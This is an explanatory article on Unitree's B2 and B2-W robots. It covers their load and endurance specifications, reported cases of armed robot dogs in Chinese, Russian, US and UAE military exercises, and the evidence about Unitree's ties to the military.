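# The Unitree B2 robot and the dispute over armed Chinese robot dogs

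## The B2 and B2-W: what the robots can carry and do

The Chinese company Unitree Robotics released the B2, a four-legged industrial robot weighing about 60 kg, in November 2023. The B2-W version has driven wheels instead of feet. Unitree is at the centre of a dispute over armed Chinese robot dogs. Martina (2026) reported for Reuters, in *How US military funding propelled China’s robot dogs*, that Chinese state television has shown another Unitree model, armed, on exercise with troops. The B2's usefulness to an army or a power company depends on how much it can carry and how far, and nearly all the figures on that come from Unitree.

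Wang Xingxing built a walking robot for his 2016 master's thesis at Shanghai University and founded Unitree in Hangzhou that same year. Martina cites company filings showing that Unitree sold more than 18,000 quadrupeds and about 5,500 humanoids in 2025.

A quadruped robot (robot dog) walks on four powered legs. A wheeled robot is usually faster and sturdier on a flat floor, so legs are useful mainly where there are stairs, kerbs or clutter. *Quadruped State of The Market* (Knuhtsen, Patel and Ciminelli, 2025) puts the ground clearance of tracked robots at 4 to 6 cm and that of wheeled robots at 12 cm at most, whereas a quadruped can step over taller obstacles. Quadrupeds are typically used for inspection, walking a round through a chemical plant or substation with a thermal camera or gas detector on their backs.

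Unitree sells small quadrupeds under the name Go and large ones under the name B. The Go1 of 2021 weighs about 12 kg. The Go2 of 2023 weighs about 15 kg and costs as little as $1,600, which has made it popular with research laboratories. The B1, the B2's predecessor, weighs about 50 kg, though *Learning Force Control for Legged Manipulation* (2024) lists it at 55 kg. The B2 can walk with a load of 40 kg, twice the B1's 20 kg, and New Atlas reported that walking time without a load rose from about two hours to five.

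### Balance, steering and navigation

The B2 has twelve electric joints, three in each leg, according to *Unitree B2 · Quadruped*, documentation from MYBOTSHOP, a firm that adapts the robot for customers. A legged robot like this must constantly make small corrections to stay upright, and laboratories that write their own software for Unitree robots have described how these corrections work. The B1 in *Learning Force Control for Legged Manipulation* has a position sensor in every joint, an inertial unit in the body that senses which way is up, and an onboard computer. The computer runs a control policy, a trained program that turns sensor readings into joint commands.

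*LoComposition* (2026), another experiment on a Unitree robot, describes a policy that runs 50 times a second. The policy takes in the joint angles and speeds, the rotation of the body, the direction of gravity and its own previous command, and computes a target angle for each joint. A faster loop sends the latest targets to the robot 500 times a second. Each joint then behaves like a damped spring. Its torque is one term proportional to its distance from the target minus another proportional to its speed.

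None of this requires cameras or lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. In *Chance-Constrained Convex MPC for Robust Quadruped Locomotion Under Parametric and Additive Uncertainties* (2024), a Go1 with 6 kg on its back crossed scattered planks at half a metre a second under a controller that had no information about the planks or the weight. A robot uses cameras and lidar when it has to find a route or judge a step ahead. Unitree lists one lidar, two depth cameras and two ordinary cameras for the B2, though this varies by configuration.

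Remote control and onboard navigation are easy to confuse on film because the robot balances and places its own feet in both cases. Under remote control, a person with a handheld controller sets the direction and speed. Under onboard navigation, software does this by building a map from lidar data, locating the robot on it and planning a path. Some of the computing can also happen off the robot. *Learning a Unified Policy for Position and Force Control in Legged Loco-Manipulation* (2025) describes a B2 fitted with a mechanical arm and run from a desktop computer over a network connection.

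Navigation is mostly an add-on for the B2. Unitree warns that some functions need a human operator or further development. In its listing *Unitree B2 Industrial Quadruped Robot*, the US reseller RobotLAB offers a basic navigation kit as an extra that raises the price from $76,900 to $87,900. In October 2025 Knuhtsen and colleagues judged that Unitree's own autonomy probably went little beyond pre-programmed actions and remote control.

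Third-party software can do better, within limits. In *Autonomous Vineyard Exploration using LiDAR Sensing*, Sweeney, Li and colleagues (2026) ran their software on a Go2-W, a small wheeled relative of the B2-W, in an English vineyard in November 2025. The robot drove up and down one row, covering 370 m in about 11 minutes without intervention. But it never turned reliably into the next row, and in preliminary runs gaps in the bare vines caused navigation errors that required an operator to reset its heading. Both findings are about a year old, and a B2 with current software may well do better.

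### Why it can hold 120 kg but walk with 40

Unitree gives two load figures for the B2. The standing load, the weight it can hold while standing still, is at least 120 kg. The walking load, which it can carry while walking continuously, is more than 40 kg. (The launch announcement, Unitree (2023), has 120 kg as the maximum standing load, which is a different claim from "at least 120" and the safer one to rely on.)

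The limit comes largely from joint torque, the twisting force that a motor can apply, which is force times distance. Suppose the B2's knee sits 20 cm behind the foot, measured horizontally, and the leg is holding up 50 kg, a force of about 490 newtons. The knee then needs about 98 newton-metres (N·m) to avoid folding. A hard landing, a high step or a stumble can multiply that. The launch announcement gives the B2's peak joint torque as about 360 N·m. An electric motor can hold its peak torque only briefly, because torque rises with current but heat rises with the square of the current. *MUJICA* (2026), a set of experiments on the Go2-W, describes Unitree's built-in motor protection cut-off, which triggers on excessive current or overheating. Sustained torque matters more for carrying a load for hours, and the product page does not give it.

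The number of feet on the ground may explain much of the threefold difference between the two ratings. A standing B2 spreads its own 60 kg and a 120 kg load over four legs, or 45 kg a leg. In a trot, a common gait for such robots, two feet are on the ground at a time, so 60 kg of robot and 40 kg of load come to 50 kg a leg. Unitree does not explain its ratings this way, and the real limits must also reflect heat and impacts. A standing robot can also straighten its legs, which reduces the torque on its knees. A moving load is also harder to balance. *Locomotion with Online Awareness of Dynamics for Precision Footholds* (2026) stacked sandbags on one side of a Go2 to shift its centre of mass, which makes walking along a narrow beam much more demanding.

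The relevant limit for anything the B2 has to deliver is 40 kg. Unitree claims that the robot can walk for more than four hours and more than 15 km with a 20 kg load, and for more than five hours and 20 km with no load. The two distances are at least consistent with each other, because the combined weight of robot and load multiplied by distance is the same for 80 kg over 15 km as for 60 kg over 20 km. Unitree publishes no range for a 40 kg load, but the same calculation suggests it would be about 12 km.

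Those ranges imply an average speed of about 4 km/h, a human walking pace. The advertised top speed is over 6 metres a second, or roughly 22 km/h, but Unitree notes in a footnote that reaching it requires a special configuration and that in practice a speed limit applies for safety. The B2 can climb a 40 cm step, staircases with steps of 20 to 25 cm and slopes steeper than 45 degrees, and can jump more than 1.6 m. It operates at temperatures from −20 to 55 °C. Unitree also claims an IP67 rating, meaning that the robot is dust-tight and survives immersion in water, which is hard to reconcile with Knuhtsen and colleagues' description of the B2 as "not waterproof".

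The obvious comparison is Spot, the robot dog of the American company Boston Dynamics, whose limits appear in Boston Dynamics' *Spot Specifications*.

| | B2 (Unitree) | Spot (Boston Dynamics) |
|---|---|---|
| Weight with battery | about 60 kg | 33.8 kg |
| Load while walking | over 40 kg | 20.43 kg recommended maximum |
| Top speed | over 6 m/s, special configuration | 1.6 m/s |
| Battery | 2,250 Wh | 564 Wh |
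| Runtime | over 5 hours, walking unloaded | about 90 minutes |

The B2 carries about twice as much as Spot but also weighs nearly twice as much, so their payloads are similar relative to body weight, at 67 per cent for the B2 and 60 per cent for Spot. The main difference is the B2's battery, which is four times the size of Spot's. Boston Dynamics gives a maximum payload for Spot and warns that tall or off-centre loads can cause trouble even below it, whereas Unitree gives a minimum figure for what the B2 can carry.

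### The wheeled version

The B2-W is a wheel-legged robot that can roll on its driven wheels or step with its legs. Unitree gives it a top speed of 20 km/h, a range of 50 km with a 40 kg load and a horizontal pull of 100 kg. In footnotes, Unitree adds that the speed and range require special configurations and that the pull assumes ideal friction with no skidding.

RobotLAB lists the B2-W at about 75 kg. To pull with a force of 100 kg on level ground, its tyres would need a friction coefficient of about 1.3, which is higher than rubber normally has on dry concrete. A load on the robot's back would press the wheels down and improve their grip. Because the 100 kg is a pulling force, the robot could tow a freely rolling cart that weighs much more.

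Some resellers list the B2-W with a top speed of 15 km/h and a range of 25 km with a 40 kg load, and they give its body weight as either 75 or 85 kg. The 20 km/h and 50 km on Unitree's current page are for special configurations. The lower figures may describe the ordinary B2-W, but Unitree does not say so, and its page gives no body weight. RobotLAB lists 75 kg for both the plain B2-W, at $88,900, and the version with the navigation kit, at $94,600. The source of the 85 kg figure is unclear. The wheels also reduce the robot's climbing ability somewhat, and RobotLAB says the B2-W can climb 16 cm stairs.

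Unitree markets the B2 for power inspection, industrial inspection and emergency rescue, and describes both versions as civilian robots on their product pages. RobotLAB names utilities, plant inspection teams and industrial integrators as the typical buyers.

### The December 2024 video and the missing tests

The B2-W drew wide attention through a video that Unitree posted on 23 December 2024. According to TechNode, the video shows the robot climbing a hill with a 40 kg load and, in a separate shot, carrying a grown man. It also shows the robot jumping from a height of 2.8 m, running through shallow water, climbing a creek against the current, turning side flips and performing Thomas flares, a gymnast's move in which the legs swing in circles around the body. Cheng (2024), in *Chinese firm's robotic canine bow-wows mkt*, adds a rotating handstand on two legs, and Zhang, in *Chinese firm unveils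 world’s first ride-on robot dog for all-terrain adventures*, adds a descent of a gravel slope of nearly 60 degrees. Cheng also gives the height of the jump as 2.8 m, but Zhang gives 1.9 m for the wheeled robot and 3 m for the standard four-legged form.

An edited company video is decent evidence that each of these things happened once, assuming that nobody doctored the footage, but poor evidence of how often they happen, because failed takes are cut. A few seconds of film also cannot show how long the robot could keep going, what state its joints were in after the landing, or whether a person was steering. The shot of the rider is the most interesting, because a grown man almost certainly weighs more than 40 kg. That does not contradict the rating, which is for sustained work, but it does suggest that the robot can exceed it for a while. Zhang quotes a robotics reviewer who had tried the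 B2-W and praised it but gave no measurements.

Independent tests would be stronger evidence than the maker's figures, but they are scarce for the B2. *Learning a Unified Policy for Position and Force Control in Legged Loco-Manipulation* used a B2 to study how a robot arm pushes and pulls, but did not test the robot's load limit. *Unitree B2 Robot*, an equipment page from the Italian public research institute ICAR-CNR, repeats the maker's figures.

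Laboratories have tested Unitree's small models more closely. In *Chance-Constrained Convex MPC for Robust Quadruped Locomotion Under Parametric and Additive Uncertainties*, a Go1 walked on flat ground at 0.25 metres per second with increasing loads. It failed at 6 kg with one controller but carried 7.3 kg with another, well above the manufacturer's recommended maximum of 5 kg. The load limit therefore depends on software as well as motors, and Unitree's rating for that robot was fairly conservative. In *MUJICA*, a Go2-W climbed an 80 cm platform without tripping its motor protection. These results make the B2's figures easier to believe, if Unitree rates its big robots as cautiously as its small ones.

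A proper endurance test is simple. *LEVA* (2025) tested an 85 kg wheel-legged cargo robot from another maker, using a calibrated external power supply in place of the battery and recording average speed and power over 10 m stretches of flat ground. It used these measurements to calculate the cost of transport, which is power divided by the product of total weight and speed. The B2's advertised battery and range give a cost of transport of about 0.7, but checking that figure would require loading a B2 and walking it until it stopped.

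### American research and the Go series

Some of the engineering in Unitree's small robots began in US research funded by the military. Martina, relying on a former US defence technology official and three researchers, connects the Go series to a programme that the US Army funded between 2010 and 2020. In 2016 a University of Pennsylvania group in that programme removed heavy central gearboxes and put the motors in the robot's legs, which helped it sense the ground better. The group built on work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had paid for. In 2019 the MIT laboratory presented a small robot called Mini Cheetah. Ben Katz, who helped to develop it, told Reuters that the Go series had dimensions almost identical to Mini Cheetah's, "to the millimeter".

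The researchers had published their findings openly, and Martina reports that Unitree did nothing underhanded in using them. Wang's thesis cites both the MIT and the Pennsylvania work. Joao Ramos, who was at the MIT laboratory at the same time as Katz, said Unitree copied Mini Cheetah's shape, structure and design, but he gave the company full credit for the engineering that made mass production possible. Unitree did not respond to Reuters, but the company says on its website that it developed its motors, reducers and controllers independently.

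Katz's comparison is about the Go series, and Martina does not trace the B2 to the Army programme. The B2 also has electric joints, but most quadrupeds now on sale do, so this alone is weak evidence of where its design came from.

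## Robot dogs with rifles: what the footage shows

Most of the Unitree robots filmed with weapons are small Go models or the older B1. In two early cases, from Russia and the United States, someone put a rocket launcher on what was almost certainly a Go1, which then sold online from $2,700.

### Rocket launchers in Russia and California

On 15 August 2022, at the Army-2022 arms fair near Moscow, a Russian company called Intellect Machines showed a robot dog under the name M-81. It had an RPG-26 anti-tank rocket launcher on its back and a black cloth over its body. The state news agency RIA Novosti filmed it walking, turning and lying down, but it did not fire, according to The Defense Post's *Russia Unveils Rocket-Launching Robot Dog* (2022).

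The robot was still recognisable under the cloth. The Insider, in *Chinese home bot passed off as combat robodog at Russia's Army 2022*, identified it as a Go1 by its octagonal head and the front cameras showing through the fabric. The War Zone, in *Russia’s Rocket-Toting Robot Dog Is Chinese, For Sale On Alibaba* (2022), matched its colour and proportions to a Unitree robot and noted that a Russian-born inventor had recently fitted a similar one with what looked like a submachine gun.

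The developers said the M-81 could shoot, but this is doubtful. The Insider puts the Go1's rated load at 3 kg and the loaded launcher's weight at 4.7 kg, although The Moscow Times' *Russian RPG-Armed Robot Dog Revealed to Be Chinese Home Bot* (2022) puts the launcher's weight at no more than 3 kg. Video bloggers who mounted guns on a Go1 found that it could fall over from the recoil, or just from carrying a gun.

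A year later the US Marine Corps showed that a Go1 can survive firing a light rocket launcher, at least while standing still. Marines and Office of Naval Research scientists ran the test at Twentynine Palms, California, on 9 September 2023, and the Marine Corps released the pictures. The War Zone reported in *Marines Test Fire Robot Dog Armed With Rocket Launcher* that the robot fired from a fixed position with sandbags on either side. The weapon was apparently an M72 training launcher, which fires a 21 mm rocket instead of the usual 66 mm one.

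This is the firmest identification of any armed Unitree robot. The War Zone recognised the Go1 from the images, and Marine Corps Times' *Watch Marines fire rocket from creepy robot goat available on Amazon* (2023) reports that a Marine spokesman confirmed the manufacturer. He also said the robot was only a stand for testing a remote trigger. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Marines Test Emerging Technologies at the Combat Center* (2023) instead describes a test of the robot's ability to "acquire and prosecute targets", but the sandbags fit the spokesman's account better.

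### Golden Dragon 2024

China and Cambodia held the Golden Dragon 2024 exercise from 16 to 30 May, partly at a training base in Kampong Chhnang province. The PLA had brought armed robot dogs to a joint exercise before. The Chinese state broadcaster CCTV showed robot dogs carrying rifles at a six-country exercise in China in November 2023, according to KSL's *China's military shows off rifle-toting robot dogs*. But Golden Dragon drew much more attention, and pictures came from visiting journalists and participating soldiers as well as CCTV.

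CCTV's report of 25 May covers two robots. The smaller one weighs 15 kg and can operate for two to four hours, according to *PLA's robot dogs demonstrate capabilities at China-Cambodia joint drills* (2024) in the state newspaper Global Times. It scouted mock streets and sent back pictures. The larger one weighs more than 50 kg and carried a QBZ-95, a Chinese assault rifle. In its drill, it led the assault team into a building to clear out several mock terrorists hiding there.

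A person steered both robots. KSL describes a remote operator, and Asia Times describes a Chinese officer holding a CD-sized black box with two short antennas. CCTV said the small robot could also plan its own route around obstacles, but planning a route is separate from firing a weapon.

The armed robot very probably fired at some point. KSL calls the robot in the building drill "rifle-firing", and Harrison Dupré, in *Video Shows China's Rifle-Equipped Robot Dog Opening Fire on Targets*, describes it shooting at targets in CCTV's clip. Asia Times describes a robot crossing open ground with black smoke coming from the barrel. AFP reported in *China shows off robot 'dogs of war' in Cambodia drills* (2024) that handlers showed journalists and officers only how the robot walked, but that was on the opening day, nine days before CCTV's report. None of the reporters says whether the rounds were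 live or blank, though blanks seem much more likely in the building drill, where people were playing terrorists.

Sources also disagree about the model. AOL's *Meet the Chinese army’s latest weapon* and Harrison Dupré both identify the robot with the rifle as a Go2. AOL relies on the Unitree name on the robot's side, which would fit any Unitree robot. Harrison Dupré says it can operate for two to four hours, which is CCTV's figure for the small scout, so she may have mixed up the two machines.

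The case for the B1 is stronger. Asia Times read the lettering "B1 Unitree" on the armed robot. The *South China Morning Post* also identified the scout as a Go2 and the robot with the rifle as a B1, according to All About Industries' *Robot dog from China attracts attention*. The weights also fit, since a Go2 weighs about 15 kg and a B1 about 50 kg. The B2, at about 60 kg, would also be "more than 50", but Majumdar's *PLA demonstrates robotic dogs for reconnaissance, combat* gives the figure as about 50 kg, and the lettering makes the B2 very unlikely.

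### The Go2 on Chinese military film

A later PLA video, "The Robot Dog's Time to Kill Has Come", does show a Go2 with an automatic rifle. The robot runs beside soldiers and hits a target, and a close-up of the Go2 logo follows. The research firm Kharon dates the release only to April, but the year must be 2025, because Kharon treats a February 2025 meeting and a drill that July as recent in the same article. Kharon does not describe how the soldiers controlled the robot. The film is good evidence that the PLA had an armed Go2 and wanted people to know. Because it is propaganda, it is only weak evidence of how well the robot shoots.

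The July drill took place at a vocational college in Chongqing. Students, staff and a military training team put a rifle on one Unitree robot and a rocket launcher on another. The second robot set fire to a target across a sports field. The college published the pictures itself.

In regular PLA units, Unitree's robots seem to do more carrying and scouting than shooting. *Quadrupedal Robots on the Roof of the World* (Younten, 2026) uses Chinese state media and official military accounts to list exercises near the Indian border. In one, in southern Xinjiang in March 2025, a Go2 handled supplies and reconnaissance while a robot wolf carried the QBZ-95. The paper is inconsistent about which model took part in a supply exercise in January 2025. Its table lists a Go2, but its text describes "B1-class" robots carrying 25 to 40 kg, and a 15 kg Go2 is unlikely to have carried that much.

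### The robot wolves

Robot wolves are not Unitree products. When they appeared at Airshow China in November 2024, Global Times's *China's military robo-wolves unveiled at Airshow China 2024* (2024) named the developer as China South Industries Group, a state-owned arms maker. More recent reports name China North Industries Group, usually called Norinco. In Asia News Network's *China’s robotic wolves add more teeth to modern combat* (2026), Zeng Kan, project manager for the robots at a Norinco institute in Sichuan, offers foreign buyers three models: Yuxue for attack, Anying for reconnaissance and Jidi for supplies. Zeng's account is probably the better source on who makes them now.

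CCTV showed the robot wolves with the PLA's 76th Group Army in July 2025. They weigh about 70 kg, and some carried rifles or rocket launchers while others carried surveillance equipment, according to Defense Mirror's *China Reveals Robot Wolves* (2025). A soldier named Hu Te said he had commanded and operated one. Khomenko, in *China Deploys Armed Robotic Dogs in Live-Fire Drills Near Russia’s Border*, calls the event a live-fire drill. Defense Mirror describes a confrontation exercise with mock suicide drones, and live rounds would seem unlikely if the two infantry companies were facing each other.

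Later that year, CCTV filmed the 72nd Group Army sending robot wolves up a beach ahead of its infantry. The Jerusalem Post quoted the brigade commander, Wang Rui, as saying that they "absorb the first wave of enemy fire", and reported that each wolf carries 20 kg and hits targets at up to 100 m.

In March 2026, CCTV showed robot wolves working as a pack in mock city streets and firing at targets, TVB News reported in *China unveils latest generation of robot wolves in urban combat* (2026). One soldier can direct a group by voice, with a sensor glove or a control stick on a rifle, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military reveals drone wolf pack capable of swarm operations*. The robots share information, so the soldier does not have to steer each one. Each can carry 25 kg and reach about 14.5 km/h, according to Tom's Hardware.

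### Mongolia and the latest Chinese drills

The label "robot wolf" has since spread to a Unitree robot. TechRadar reported in the headline of *China outs Nvidia-powered AS2-W quad-wheel 'robot wolf'* that an armed version of the AS2-W, a 25 kg wheeled Unitree model, had surfaced in joint drills in Mongolia. The article places the AS2-W at the Chinese-Mongolian exercise Steppe Partner 2026 but attributes fire support only to "similar robotic platforms". It names no weapon and doesn't explain how the robot was identified, so the presence of an armed AS2-W in Mongolia is possible but unconfirmed.

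The clearest recent report of live fire does not name the robot dogs' model. *直击陆军第78集团军某旅机器狗实弹射击演练* (王, 石 and colleagues, 2026), a November photo report for China National Radio's website, shows a brigade of the 78th Group Army on a field range. The caption describes a live-ammunition exercise with robot dogs under precise remote control. *Unmanned Equipment Deployed in Combat Training* (China Military Online, 2026), a PLA video from August, also shows robot dogs without identifying them.

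### The B2 in Abu Dhabi, and the fakes

The B2 itself appears to have been used in a military exercise outside China. In early 2026, soldiers from the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan cleared buildings at a training centre in Abu Dhabi during an exercise called Peace Shield 2026, and both defence ministries released video. At least five quadrupeds took part, two of them with wheels and lidar. In *New unmanned systems seen in joint UAE, Azerbaijan exercise*, a report for the defence publication Janes, Binnie writes that they looked identical to Unitree's B2. He describes them as supporting the soldiers and mentions no weapons on them. The identification rests on appearance alone, but it is more convincing because the B2 is available with wheels.

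Searches have found no verified footage of a B2 or B2-W carrying a weapon. When the B2-W's acrobatic video came out in December 2024, online commenters suggested the military uses that Zhang mentioned. Arming a B2 would not be hard, because it can walk with more than 40 kg and people have already put weapons on much smaller Unitree robots.

Fake videos make such searches harder. In February 2026, *Fact check* (Steinwehr, 2026) examined two popular videos of Unitree humanoids firing rifles, one of which also included four-legged robots, and found that both were AI-made. In the first, a magazine vanishes from a rifle and a robot passes through a stack of sandbags. The creator had labelled the clips as AI-generated on the Chinese video site Bilibili, but other people reposted them as real, and someone added a fake logo of the broadcaster CCTV to the second. A broadcaster's logo on a reposted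 clip is therefore weak evidence that the clip is real until someone finds the original broadcast.

### What an armed robot dog can do

Armed robots appeal to armies because a robot can go round a corner before a soldier does. Aaron Safadi, who headed the emerging technology section of the Marine group that ran the California test, said that the weapon could move closer to its target while the Marine stayed behind cover. The War Zone described this as especially useful against armoured vehicles in cities, where getting close improves the chance of a hit but is very dangerous for soldiers on foot.

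The larger robots can carry a rifle without much difficulty. A loaded assault rifle weighs around 4 kg, and the B1 can walk with a 20 kg load. Battery life limits them more. Younten puts it at under five hours for military robot dogs in general, and a robot that is meant to return has to save some of that charge for the trip back.

Recoil is worse for light robots. A 4-gram bullet leaving the barrel at 900 metres a second has a momentum of 3.6 kg·m/s, and the propellant gas adds perhaps 50% more. A 15 kg robot whose feet did not grip would jerk backwards at about 0.36 metres a second with every shot, and a 50 kg robot at about 0.11. The rifle also sits above the robot's centre of mass, so each shot tips the body. A controller can correct for this between single shots, but in automatic fire it has only about a tenth of a second to do so. This may partly explain why the wolves' stated range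 is 100 m, while a soldier can use a modern rifle at several hundred.

Remote control needs a radio link, which walls weaken and an enemy can jam. Hackers also found a flaw in the Go1 that let them immobilise it with a cheap handheld device, according to The Insider. An army could replace the civilian radio and software, but that would reduce the robot's price advantage.

Chinese commentators are more enthusiastic. Fu Qianshao, a military analyst, told Global Times that ground robots could change the battlefield even more than aerial drones, and that facing them might make soldiers more likely to surrender. After Golden Dragon, an unnamed Chinese expert argued that the robots must be fairly mature because armies rarely bring new equipment to a joint exercise. This argument is weak because armies also use joint exercises to show off. Sophal Ear, a political scientist at Arizona State University,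 told Asia Times that the Cambodian display was more a demonstration of technology than a direct threat.

Analysts who spoke to Kharon in 2025 expected robots like Unitree's to have limited battlefield use for now. Younten is more alarmed and believes the PLA has made quadrupeds a standard part of its forces facing India, but also cites evidence that many line units lack the skill and confidence to use autonomous systems in combat. Nearly all the Chinese evidence comes from exercises that the PLA staged and filmed itself. Ukrainian infantry tried a quadruped at the front in Toretsk in August 2024, Janes reported, but it was a small remote-controlled robot for reconnaissance.

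### Who pulls the trigger

The operator of a remotely fired rifle watches through a camera, chooses the target and gives the command to shoot, while an autonomous weapon chooses its target and fires by itself. A robot that finds its own way through a building can still carry a remotely fired rifle, but reporters often fail to distinguish autonomous movement from autonomous firing. The Jerusalem Post called the wolves on the beach "autonomous ground machines", and the Washington think tank FDD called them "semi-autonomous" in *State Television Shows Chinese Military Using LiDAR-Equipped Robotic “Wolves” During Amphibious Assault* (2025). Futurism, writing about the wolves more generally, said an operator controlled them remotely.

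A shot fired by remote control looks the same on film as one the robot fires on its own, so the evidence has to come from what armies and manufacturers disclose. Chinese accounts of Golden Dragon and the 78th Group Army's live-fire exercise describe remote control. Tom's Hardware reports that the 2026 wolf packs can identify and target by themselves but need a person's confirmation before they strike. That safeguard may be only a software setting, which an army could remove without visibly changing the robot.

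Chinese researchers are aiming for "large-scale full autonomy", according to Tom's Hardware. Cheung (2025) suggested in testimony to a US congressional commission that the PLA's centralised command structure might slow the move towards autonomy.

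## Unitree's opposition to armed robots and the evidence of military ties

Unitree has publicly opposed armed robots since 2022, and no published evidence shows that it has ever fitted a weapon to a robot. But Chinese universities that do weapons research have bought its robots, which is hard to reconcile with the company's claim to have no dealings with "any military-related parties". None of the known purchases included a B2.

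### Unitree's statements

Unitree first had to explain itself in August 2022, after a Go1 carrying a rocket launcher appeared near Moscow. In the South China Morning Post's *Chinese robotic dog maker Unitree distances itself from Russian report*, co-founder Chen Li said that Unitree had not known of such uses, makes all its products for civilians and does not support military applications. The company also said it could not trace the robot's origin, and blamed resellers. This explanation is believable for the Go1, because anyone could order one online.

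In October 2022 Unitree signed an open letter against arming general-purpose robots. Axios' *Boston Dynamics pledges not to weaponize its robots* (2022) lists the other signers as Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics and Open Robotics. Open Robotics' *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized* (2022) names Unitree among the organisations that helped write the letter.

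In Boston Dynamics' *An Open Letter to the Robotics Industry and our Communities*, the signers pledge not to weaponise their robots or the software behind them, and not to support anyone else in doing so. They also promise to review customers' intended applications carefully, but only "when possible", and to explore technical features that might reduce the risk of weaponisation.

The pledge does not rule out selling unarmed robots to an army, and its signers do not object to the technologies that states already use "to defend themselves and uphold their laws". An army could buy a B2 to carry supplies, and Unitree would arguably have kept the pledge. The pledge has no auditor or penalty, and it does not require signers to act if they learn of an armed robot. The signers seem to have had hobbyists in mind. They complain of "makeshift efforts" by a small number of people, and Boston Dynamics'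 chief executive, Robert Playter, told Axios that he was worried about individuals.

Unitree made its broadest denial in May 2024, after CCTV showed the robot with the rifle in Cambodia. The company said it does not sell to China's military and has no "contractual or business relationship with any military-related parties", NZ Herald reported. HongShan, a venture capital firm that had invested in Unitree, said the company could not control what people obtained from third parties. *The Hidden System Turning Chinese Tech Companies into Military Suppliers* (Sun, 2026) quotes Unitree as saying in August 2025 that it "has always been a civilian robotics company" and that third parties had made every military modification.

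The Pentagon listed Unitree as a Chinese military company in June 2026, along with Alibaba and Baidu. Alibaba and Baidu publicly rejected the label, according to WNYC's *Pentagon labels tech giant Alibaba and car maker BYD*. No similar statement from Unitree has turned up, and the company did not answer Martina's questions that August.

In a notice on its B2 page, Unitree politely asks users to "refrain from making any dangerous modifications" but specifies no consequence for ignoring the request.

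### The purchase records

Most of the evidence about buyers comes from two American investigations. The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), which studies competition with the Chinese Communist Party, cited Chinese tender notices in a letter of 6 May 2025. A wider review, which Kharon published two months later, covered procurement data from 2018 to May 2025.

| Buyer | Record and date | Product | Source |
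|---|---|---|---|
| Tianjin special police | contract notices, June 2021 | quadruped, model unstated | House Select Committee on the CCP |
| Beihang University | tender result, August 2021 | unstated | House Select Committee on the CCP |
| North University of China | tender result, December 2022 | unstated | House Select Committee on the CCP, Kharon |
| Harbin Institute of Technology, Nanjing University of Aeronautics | procurement data, 2018 to May 2025 | unstated | Kharon |
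| Tongji University | orders in 2021 and March 2025 | quadrupeds in 2021; 10 humanoids and other products in 2025 | Kharon |

The committee describes the Beihang, North University and police deals as sales by Unitree. But neither the committee nor Kharon names the winning bidders, so resellers may have made some or all of the sales.

The police, Beihang and North University purchases cannot have included a B2, because Unitree released it only in November 2023. The later records do not mention one. The committee's claim that the B2 has "military-grade thermal imaging" and a payload of 240 kg comes from a post on the Chinese content platform Toutiao by someone called "Unaging Captain". The payload figure is twice the standing load that Unitree advertises.

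North University of China, known as the "First School for People's Ordnance" for its part in PLA weapons research, is the most awkward customer for Unitree. Kharon reports that the university's documents gave the purpose of the purchase as "weapon science and technology". The phrase probably names the department that was spending the money rather than a plan for the robot, since the tender's title refers to building up the academic discipline of ordnance science. Still, a weapons department bought the robot two months after Unitree had promised to review its customers' intended uses. Any serious review should have caught this if Unitree sold the robot directly, but if a reseller sold it, Unitree may never have seen the tender.

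The Beihang record is weaker evidence. Its title refers to force-feedback gloves, which let the wearer feel virtual or remote objects. The order could also have included a robot, but the committee does not explain this.

Kharon found that at least eight of Unitree's university customers hold licences for classified defence research or manufacturing, and at least five are on American or Canadian export control lists. Harbin and Nanjing belong to the "Seven Sons of National Defence", a group of universities that support the Chinese arms industry. Nearly 30 Chinese institutions bought Unitree products over five years, so the eight may be a quarter or more of the total. These large universities also do ordinary robotics work, and Tongji said it wanted its robots for research and student training. The purchases show that defence researchers can easily get Unitree's robots, but not that any were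 passed on to a PLA unit. Kharon says it remains unclear how the PLA got the ones in its exercises.

The Tianjin purchase was for policing and came more than a year before the open letter, which does not object to law enforcement.

A sale to the PLA would directly contradict Unitree. *China's War Wolves* (Singleton, Burnham and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to alleging one. It says that military institutions and the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force, have sought robot-dog support services through firms including Unitree. It names no model or date and cites an October 2025 Reuters report. That report, which NDTV published as *Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms*, describes a November 2024 PLA tender for robot dogs that would scout together and clear explosives. Reuters could not establish whether anyone had fulfilled the tender, which is much weaker evidence of who supplied the PLA than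 of what the PLA wanted.

### State money and business partners

Unitree has had help from the Chinese state. According to a government document cited by Kharon, emergency funding "brought it back to life" in 2017, when it was close to collapse. Hangzhou has since named it one of the city's "six little dragons", a group of favoured technology firms. Sun found in the prospectus for Unitree's stock market listing that the company received tax benefits of 75.9 million yuan (about $10.6 million) in the first nine months of 2025, nearly 7 per cent of its revenue for the period. A later version of the prospectus, *首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市招股说明书* (2026), lists the China Internet Investment Fund and a Beijing fund for the robotics industry among Unitree's shareholders.

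This support shows that the state wants Unitree to succeed, but the state wants the same for many Chinese firms that make nothing for the army. The Department of Defense's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) bases Unitree's designation on similar links, namely indirect state ownership and affiliation, and its status as a "Little Giant", a government label for promising specialised firms. The Unitree entry cites no weapon or PLA contract.

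The evidence that Unitree works with the makers of the robot wolves is even weaker. The House committee says that Unitree signed a partnership with Chongqing Jianshe Industry in 2025, and it names that company as one of the wolves' developers. The committee cites two sources for the partnership, a post on the messaging app Weixin and another source with the word "speculation" in its title.

In April 2026, Kharon found a better-documented but more distant connection through a shared business partner, the Hangzhou firm Baweitong. In February, Baweitong had signed a cooperation agreement with Wuba Intelligent Technology, the state-owned company that Kharon identifies as the wolves' maker. In March, Baweitong and Unitree released a firefighting reconnaissance robot dog. Kharon reports no sale or transfer of technology between Unitree and Wuba.

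Unitree has worked more directly with Huawei. In 2023, the two companies jointly developed a civilian inspection robot, four years after Washington blacklisted Huawei and imposed sweeping technology restrictions on it.

### Whether Unitree arms robots or knowingly supplies the army

Unitree did not fit the weapon in any case where the installer is known, such as those in Moscow, California and Chongqing. The House committee's footnotes include an American product, the Thermonator, which is a Unitree robot with a flamethrower. Nobody has disclosed who put the rifles on the PLA's Go2 and B1. Unitree's engineers could have helped, but there is no evidence that they did.

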